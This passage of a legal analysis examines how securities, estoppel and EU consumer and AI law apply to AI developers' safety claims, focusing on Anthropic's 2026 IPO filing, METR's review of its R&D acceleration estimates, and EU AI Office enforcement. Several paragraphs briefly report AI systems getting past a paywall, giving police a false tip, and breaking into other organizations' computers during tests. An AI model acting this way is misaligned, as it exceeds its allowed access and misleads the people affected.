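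Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud, can apply to almost anything a company tells the public, including a blog post or a safety report. An investor who sues must show that a statement was false or misleading about something material, meaning important to a reasonable investor's decision. She must also show that the speaker intended to deceive or was reckless about the truth, that she relied on the statement, and that it caused her loss. Her complaint must include facts that make intent or recklessness at least as plausible as any innocent explanation. She usually has to write the complaint before she can demand the company's internal documents.

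Investors can prove reliance more easily than people bringing a promissory estoppel claim. If many people trade a company's shares, judges presume that the share price reflects the company's public statements. An investor who bought at that price can therefore count as having relied on a safety report she never read.

Section 11 of the Securities Act, the law at issue in Omnicare, covers fewer statements but is stricter about them.

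| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Almost any public statement that could affect trading in the shares | The registration statement, as it stood when it took effect |
| State of mind | Intent or recklessness | Irrelevant for the company; directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing they investigated with reasonable care |
| Reliance | Required, though judges often presume it | Usually not required |
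| Loss | The investor must prove that the falsehood caused it | The company must prove that something else caused it |
| Who can sue | People who bought or sold the shares | Buyers who can trace their shares to that registration statement |

Lawyers are using securities laws against AI companies more often. Pao and colleagues counted seven AI-related securities suits in 2023, fifteen in 2024 and fourteen in the first nine months of 2025. Many of these suits accuse a company of exaggerating what its AI can do rather than of hiding a danger.

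### Forecasts in a first sale of shares

The 1995 law that protects companies' forecasts excludes any forecast "made in connection with an initial public offering", a company's first sale of shares to the public. The usual explanation is that the company has no record as a public company for investors to compare with its forecasts.

Suppose a developer writes, "We expect our safeguards to keep pace with our models", and adds a specific warning that they might not. In a quarterly report, the warning would normally protect the company from investors' claims for damages, even if its executives privately expected the safeguards to fall behind. That protection would not apply in the registration statement for its initial public offering, but the developer could still argue that it honestly held the opinion, or rely on an older judge-made rule under which a specific warning can stop a forecast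 from being misleading.

### Massey and BP

On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine's owner, Massey Energy, had told investors that safety was a priority and had published a low rate of injuries causing missed work. Shareholders alleged that the rate was false and that Massey routinely broke safety rules. In *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation* (2012), a federal judge refused to dismiss the case or to treat the safety statements as puffery. The company that had bought Massey later settled for $265 million.

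The criminal case against Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, ended differently. Prosecutors charged him with misleading investors after the explosion, partly over Massey's statement that it did not condone safety violations. In 2015, a jury convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards but acquitted him of the charges about false statements. Prosecutors had to prove those charges beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than shareholders must meet in a civil suit.

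Before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, which killed 11 workers, BP told investors that it was introducing a new safety management system. Investors alleged that BP had not made clear that the system excluded rigs owned by contractors, such as the Deepwater Horizon. A federal judge in Texas let claims about some of BP's safety statements proceed. An AI developer could face a similar claim if it told investors that it constantly monitored its AI agents but did not mention that the monitoring excluded experimental models.

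After the Deepwater Horizon spill began, BP told investors that about 5,000 barrels of oil were leaking a day. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the sale of shares, BP's internal data suggested that the flow could be as high as 146,000 barrels a day. In 2012, BP agreed to pay $525 million to settle the SEC's case. Unlike a private investor, the SEC does not have to prove that anyone relied on a statement or lost money.

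Investors who had bought BP shares before the spill argued that BP had hidden how likely a disaster was, and they sought compensation for the fall in the share price after it happened. In *Ludlow v. BP* (2015), the Fifth Circuit refused to let them sue as a class on that theory, because some of them might have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk. The same problem could arise with an AI developer whose investors had already read that its technology might cause a catastrophe, since many of them would probably have accepted a somewhat higher risk.

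### Codes of conduct and general assurances

Investors usually lose lawsuits over statements that only describe a company's values. Hewlett-Packard publicized its code of business conduct after a scandal in 2006, and its chief executive, Mark Hurd, endorsed it. He resigned in 2010 after the company found that he had broken the code, and the share price fell. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), the Ninth Circuit rejected the investors' suit because a code of conduct is "inherently aspirational", meaning that it sets out how people should behave without claiming that everyone does. The judges also noted that the SEC requires companies to disclose whether they have such a code, so treating a code as a factual claim would let investors sue almost any company whose executives misbehaved.

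*Singh v. Cigna* (2019) concerned a health insurer's statements to investors about Medicare, the federal health program for older people. Cigna had said that it had policies for complying with Medicare's rules and that it expected to keep spending significant resources on compliance. In 2016, regulators stopped it from enrolling new Medicare customers because of serious failures. The Second Circuit called the suit a "creative attempt to recast corporate mismanagement as securities fraud". It found Cigna's statements too general for investors to rely on, partly because Cigna had also stressed how complicated the rules were.

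An AI developer could use the Hewlett-Packard ruling to defend its safety framework, since California now requires large developers to publish one. But a framework can contain both aspirations and descriptions of current practice. "We seek to develop AI responsibly" resembles Hewlett-Packard's code, while "an outside laboratory tested this model before release" is closer to Massey's injury rate, because an investor could check it against the company's records.

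### Warnings about things that have already happened

A risk factor is a warning in a company's filing about something that could hurt the business. It can mislead if the company says a danger might occur when it already has. A New York judge compared this to warning a hiking companion that there might be a ditch ahead while knowing the Grand Canyon was a foot away.

In its 2016 annual report, Facebook warned investors that outsiders could gain improper access to users' data, which could harm its reputation and business. The company had known since late 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had received user data in breach of Facebook's rules. Facebook's shares fell sharply in 2018 after news reports revealed how many users' data the firm had received.

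In *In re Facebook* (2023), the Ninth Circuit let investors proceed with claims about these risk factors. The majority held that the warnings could mislead because they presented improper access as hypothetical after it had occurred, even if it had not yet damaged Facebook's business. Judge Patrick Bumatay, dissenting, read the warnings as being about that future damage. His reading fits Facebook's wording fairly well, but many investors would want to know that the event most likely to cause the damage had already happened. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, then dismissed the case in 2024 without ruling.

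The GitLab investors made a similar argument and lost because they could not show that any of the risks had occurred. AI developers have had more incidents to disclose. According to Ortutay, Anthropic warned in its share filing that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". The complaint by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits cites news reports that an Anthropic model gave Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder and that Claude got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data.

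An investor might argue that the word "could" was misleading because those incidents had already happened. Anthropic would have good grounds to reply that a judge would read the warning together with the company's other disclosures, and that the press had reported both incidents before the shares went on sale. Facebook's investors, by contrast, alleged that the company had hidden how serious the problem was.

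### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated October 26, and the company amended it on November 2, 10 and 17. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), the sale on November 18 valued the company at $1.5 trillion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reported that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous IPO.

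#### The insurance warning

Anthropic warned that its insurance might not provide "sufficient coverage" for the harm a catastrophic AI incident could cause. In the November 10 version, the nonprofits understood this to mean that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the risk. Zeballos-Roig, in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, described the October version as a warning that there might be no single insurer with the capacity to cover the risk. Zeballos-Roig's reading is much milder, because companies often divide a large risk among many insurers.

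Anthropic's warning that a disaster might be uninsured makes it hard for investors to claim later that the company hid this possibility. The warning would be misleading if insurers had already refused to cover such incidents and Anthropic had described this only as something that might happen. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company did disclose one actual shortfall, in which its insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The article also reports that Anthropic had given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without a limit.

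#### The threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for when AI dramatically speeds up AI research. The company meets it if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as would take two years without significant help from AI. AI, rather than more staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase.

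*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's filing. In October, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2, it added that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards. The Facebook ruling encourages this kind of correction, and Anthropic made it before selling any shares to the public.

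In the November 2 version, Anthropic also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it wrote that it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current models. The day before, in a safety report on its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, although it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

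Anthropic's statement that it made a determination is a claim of fact, while its expectations are a forecast. Under Omnicare, the forecast could mislead if Anthropic left out important facts about its basis. For example, if its researchers had concluded that current models had already doubled the pace of progress, investors might complain that the company had presented an observed change as a prediction. There is no public evidence that the researchers had concluded this. Investors cannot easily check, because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

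### METR's review of the August risk report

Anthropic had been more reassuring in August, when it said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. The nonprofit METR read a private version of the report as part of a wider investigation. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that Anthropic had invited METR's researchers in and shared internal data with them over about 11 weeks.

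On November 5, METR concluded that the public version of the report understated the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. At that rate, a year of research produces 1.97 years of progress at the old pace, about 11 days short of the twofold threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

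In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Zinner reported that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion and had not seen the redacted material.

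The nonprofit METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic did not immediately comment when METR published its findings. On December 4, its head for the UK and Ireland, Pip White, answered questions from a committee of the British Parliament in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that the company "broadly" agreed with METR's conclusions about the current acceleration. White defended the redactions as protecting commercially sensitive information that could speed up other developers, but accepted that they made METR's work hard to verify. The letter did not address METR's criticism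 of the August report.

### What an investor would have to prove against Anthropic

The phrase "less than a factor of two" is literally true of 1.97, but a true statement can still be a misleading half-truth. An investor could argue that Anthropic should have disclosed how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain it was. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, but half-truths can. The Court gave the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake and tells his parents that he had dessert. The gap between 1.97 and two is tiny compared with the gap between BP's public figure and its internal data, but it matters more than its size suggests because two was Anthropic's own threshold.

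An investor could not base a section 11 claim on the August report, because it was not part of the registration statement. She would have to find an error in the filing as it read when it took effect, so the November 10 wording matters only if Anthropic kept it. She could sue over the August report under Rule 10b-5, but Anthropic's shares were not publicly traded until November 19. By then, METR's criticism had been public for two weeks, so a judge would probably assume the market already knew about it.

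Intent would also be hard to prove. A company trying to deceive people about its rate of progress would be unlikely to show an outside evaluator the less reassuring version of its report and let the evaluator publish a critical review. The investor could answer that Anthropic kept most of the important evidence secret, but protecting trade secrets is a plausible innocent reason for doing so.

The investor would then have to show that the information mattered to the value of the shares, which is complicated because faster research is also good for business. Someone who bought the shares without knowing how fast Anthropic was improving might have paid less than they were worth. Her best argument would be that reaching the threshold brings costs, such as extra security or a new regulation that slows the company down.

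Finally, an investor suing under section 11 would need a loss. Anthropic's shares rose on their first day of trading, and section 11 gives no damages to a buyer whose shares are worth more than she paid. If the price had fallen to $60 by the time she sued, she could claim up to $23 for each share she bought at $83. If every buyer in the offering did the same, the total would be about $22.5 billion, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic could prove had another cause. No court has found that Anthropic misled investors.

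### Why investor warnings create other risks

Investor law gives companies strong reasons to warn about everything. A warning makes it harder for investors to claim that the company hid a danger, and it can help disprove intent. Pao and colleagues describe a December 2025 decision in which the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit over Tesla's claims about self-driving cars. Tesla had warned investors that the technology was highly complex, which made it harder to infer fraud from its missed deadlines.

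*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk factors in Anthropic's filing ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. The most serious warnings can be hard to find in such a long list. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the company still played down the danger, because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and wanted to sound like a normal business.

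Non-investors can also use these warnings as evidence, as the nonprofits did with Anthropic's insurance warning. Deleting that warning to avoid helping them would have been risky for Anthropic, because if an uninsured disaster had followed, investors could have sued over the omission without proving intent.

The company's lawyers can reduce the conflict by warning about AI in general, but an investor may argue that the warning was too vague to cover the particular danger that arose. Judges can also help by telling jurors that the law requires companies to disclose unlikely risks. Jurors who know this should treat the warning as weaker evidence that the company expected a disaster.

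Full disclosure can also leave a developer freer to keep its safety promises. Anthropic told investors in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance their financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. If Anthropic later delayed a profitable model because it was unsafe, shareholders would struggle to claim they had not been warned.

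## How the law differs in Britain, Australia and the European Union

A safety promise that would support a lawsuit in California may not support one in London, Sydney or Berlin, even though developers sell the same models with the same promises there. American courts may let a person sue over a promise because she relied on it, but English courts generally do not.

### A defense in England

The English rule comes from a 1947 case in which the judge Alfred Denning said that a landlord who had agreed to halve the rent on a block of flats during the Second World War could not later demand the other half for those years. Some lawyers took this to mean that anyone could sue to enforce a promise they had relied on.

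Denning rejected that reading in *Combe v Combe* (1951). A husband had promised his wife £100 a year when they divorced, but paid nothing. She sued about seven years later and lost in the Court of Appeal. Denning wrote that the principle "does not create new causes of action" and only stops people from insisting on their strict legal rights when that would be unjust. Another judge, Norman Birkett, called it a shield and not a sword. The wife had not applied to a court for maintenance, but this did not create a contract because her husband had not asked her to hold back in exchange for the money. The decision is still good law, according to a March 2026 update to LawTeacher's *Combe v Combe*.

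Even a long business relationship may not help a claimant. Baird Textile had supplied clothes to Marks & Spencer for thirty years when the retailer ended the arrangement without warning. In 2001, the Court of Appeal rejected Baird's claims, including one based on estoppel.

The tutoring company whose developer broke an emailed promise of outside testing would face the same obstacle in England. A court there would not use promissory estoppel to compensate the company for its $320,000 loss.

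The company could still use the email to defend itself. Suppose the developer's terms let it change models at any time and required customers to give three months' notice before leaving. The company leaves at once, and the developer sues for $45,000 in fees. The company could argue that the developer had given up its right to switch to an untested model, so by switching it had stopped supplying the service the company agreed to pay for. If the argument worked, the company would not have to pay the $45,000, but it would not receive any compensation.

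Contract law might give the tutoring company more. In a 1951 case, a paint manufacturer assured the owners of Shanklin Pier that its paint would last at least seven years, so they told their contractor to buy it. The paint lasted about three months. The judge held that the manufacturer had made a binding promise to the owners, who had given something in return by having their contractor order the paint. The tutoring company could argue that it chose the developer in return for the promise of testing. That argument would be much harder to make if the email had arrived six months after the company signed up, or if the developer's terms excluded earlier assurances.

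A Scottish court can enforce a one-sided promise even if the other person gave nothing in return and did not rely on it, as long as the speaker intended to be legally bound. A business does not have to put such a promise in writing. Reliance on a public safety pledge would therefore matter less in Scotland than in England or California, but the company could still deny that it meant to be legally bound.

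### A basis for a claim in Australia

In late 1983, the retailer Waltons Stores was negotiating to lease a shop that a couple named Maher would build for it in Nowra, New South Wales. The Mahers' solicitor warned that the building would not be ready on time unless the parties concluded the agreement within days. He added that the Mahers did not want to demolish a newer part of the old building until they knew there was no problem. Waltons' solicitor replied that the company had told him the latest changes to the lease were acceptable. He then wrote that he would tell the Mahers' solicitor the next day if the company objected to any of the changes.

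He raised no objection, so the Mahers signed their copy and went ahead with the demolition. Waltons was reconsidering its plans, and when it learned that it was not yet bound, it told its solicitors to "go slow". It knew about the demolition but did not say it was withdrawing until January, when the new building was about 40 percent complete.

In *Waltons Stores (Interstate) Ltd v Maher* (1988), the High Court of Australia ruled for the Mahers even though Waltons had never completed the contract. Chief Justice Mason and Justice Wilson considered the objection that enforcing such a promise would undermine the rule that a contract needs an exchange. They answered that a broken promise alone is not enough for a court to step in. The court could do so here because Waltons had encouraged the Mahers to believe that the deal would go through, then kept quiet while they spent money on it.

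Justice Brennan reached the same result with a more detailed test. The claimant must have believed that a particular legal relationship existed, or expected one that the other side would not be free to abandon. The other side must have encouraged that belief or expectation, and must have known or intended that the claimant would act on it. The claimant must have acted on it and stand to suffer a loss as a result, and the other side must have failed to prevent that loss.

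An Australian tutoring company could satisfy most of this test with the vice president's email. The hardest part would be showing that it expected a legal relationship. The Mahers were waiting for a signed lease, while the tutoring company had only an email and a monthly subscription. If the developer's standard terms allowed it to change models at any time, the company would struggle to show that it believed the developer was no longer free to do so. Mason and Wilson's reasoning suits the company better, because they thought that encouraging someone to expect a promise to be kept could be enough.

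The developer's silence could also matter. If its staff knew in September that nobody had arranged outside testing, saw that the company was still adapting its software, and said nothing until the switch in December, their conduct would look much like Waltons' decision to go slow.

The Mahers received damages in place of the lease they had expected, not just their building costs. In a 1990 case about a navy collision, some of the High Court's judges stressed that the remedy should be proportionate to the harm caused by relying on the promise. Under that approach, the tutoring company would be more likely to recover its $320,000 than the $900,000 profit it had hoped for.

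Australia's consumer law may offer an easier claim. It prohibits misleading conduct in trade, and both businesses and consumers can seek damages for losses caused by it. A statement about the future counts as misleading if the speaker had no reasonable grounds for it, and the speaker has to produce evidence of those grounds. A developer that had promised outside testing without contacting any laboratory would have little such evidence.

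### Contradicting one's own conduct in civil-law countries

Most of continental Europe has civil-law systems, which rely mainly on written codes. Many recognize a principle against *venire contra factum proprium*, Latin for going against one's own earlier conduct. German judges base it on section 242 of the Civil Code, which requires people to perform their obligations in good faith.

The principle against contradicting oneself is narrower than it sounds. German law generally lets people change their minds unless their earlier conduct gave someone else good reason to trust that it would continue, or other special circumstances make the change unfair. The international contract principles published by UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome, are stricter. They require the other party to have reasonably relied on the understanding to its detriment. France's highest civil court held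 in 2009 that contradicting oneself at another's expense does not automatically bar a claim.

Suppose a hospital in Munich switches off its own chatbot filter because of the developer's assurance about drug doses. After an accident, the developer argues that the hospital was careless to run the chatbot without a filter. A German judge could reject that argument because the developer had encouraged the hospital's decision. Unlike judicial estoppel, this would not require the developer to have won an earlier case with its statement.

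The principle would do little for the general public. Musk, for example, could hardly have used it against OpenAI's motion to exclude Stuart Russell, because he would have struggled to show that he had relied on Altman's signature on the extinction warning. Like the English rule, the principle mostly limits how people may use rights they already have. Someone who wants compensation usually needs another legal basis. German courts, for example, can order a company to pay someone's wasted costs if it led them to think a contract was certain, then broke off negotiations without good reason.

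### Broken codes of conduct under EU consumer law

EU consumer protection law deals directly with companies that break voluntary commitments. Under Article 6(2)(b) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive 2005/29/EC*, 2005), a company can mislead consumers by breaking a commitment in a code of conduct it has agreed to follow. The commitment must be "firm" and "capable of being verified", and the company must have indicated to consumers that the code binds it. The breach must also be likely to lead the average consumer to make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made.

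The directive defines a code broadly enough to cover rules for a whole business sector, as long as no law imposes them, although it was not written with AI laboratories in mind. The few EU-wide codes that existed before it included a trustmark for online shops and a code of ethics for timeshare companies, according to the legal scholar Pavillon.

The table shows how each condition applies to the promise developers made in Seoul in 2024 "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring a risk below their own threshold.

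| Condition | The Seoul promise | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| It is part of a code of conduct | It covers a business sector, and no law imposed it | Probably |
| The company undertook to follow the code | The signatories agreed to it publicly | Probably |
| The commitment is firm | The wording is firm, but each company sets its own threshold | Arguable |
| Someone can verify it | Outsiders need a measurable threshold and the test results | Only for some companies |
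| The company told consumers that the code binds it | The Seoul document is not marketing, but a product page would be | Only if the company repeated the promise to consumers |
| The company broke the commitment | It must have developed or deployed a model above its own threshold | Depends on evidence the company holds |
| The failure was likely to affect consumers' decisions | A buyer must have been likely to choose differently | Doubtful |

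The last condition is probably the hardest to meet. A person choosing a chatbot to plan meals may not care about its maker's threshold for biological weapons, and switching to another signatory would not have avoided the issue. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2013 that purchasing decisions include a decision to enter a shop. A regulator might therefore argue that a safety pledge persuaded people to open a subscription page, even if they did not subscribe.

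The developers' promise in Seoul to publish a safety framework by early 2025 was much easier to verify, because anyone could check whether a company had published one. But consumers were even less likely to choose a chatbot because of that promise.

It is less clear whether one company's safety framework counts as a code. The directive allows a single trader to be responsible for writing a code, which supports treating the framework as one. But the definition refers to rules for "traders who undertake to be bound", and a company could argue that this covers only rules that several businesses can sign up to.

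Regulators also have simpler options. A false statement about a company's safety practices can be misleading even if it has nothing to do with a code. A company that falsely claims to have signed a code breaks the rules whether or not the claim would have changed what consumers did. These rules protect only consumers, so a hospital that bought a chatbot could not use them.

### What signing the EU's AI code does

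In July 2025, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for AI developers. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models and commits them to adopt and follow a safety framework.

The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to meet rules on documentation and copyright. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce serious risks. A company that signs the code can follow it to show that it complies with the act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A company that does not sign must show compliance in another way.

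Someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, must sign the code. In return, the European Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether the signatory is following the code. But the fines are for breaking the AI Act, so a signatory that departs from the code can still argue that it met its legal duties by other means. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a developer can owe a penalty simply for breaking its own framework.

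Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright separately. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories, but the act still covers any models they offer in the EU.

### Enforcement as of December 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Commission must wait until August 2027 to enforce the duties for models that were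 on the market before August 2025.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, wrote that the office had moved away from its earlier, very cooperative approach. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A company that gives it incorrect or misleading answers can be fined for that alone, so a safety claim made in reply to the office carries more legal risk than the same claim in a blog post.

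In October, the EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about tests in which their models had broken into other organizations' computers, including Hugging Face's. The companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the office had found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

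Formal investigations could begin in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of December 6, the Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

The companies' best defense may be that the act exempts research. Legal experts have questioned whether the act covers these incidents, because the incidents happened during testing. The Commission could answer that a company with an advanced model on the market must assess the risks of developing such models as well as selling them. That argument is stronger if the tested model was a version of one already on sale than if it was a separate experiment. Signing the code would not settle the question, because a voluntary code cannot extend the Commission's power to fine companies.

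The Commission also has to check whether what developers tell it is true. Uuk summarized an open letter to EU leaders in which several advocacy groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, warned that the act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results itself.
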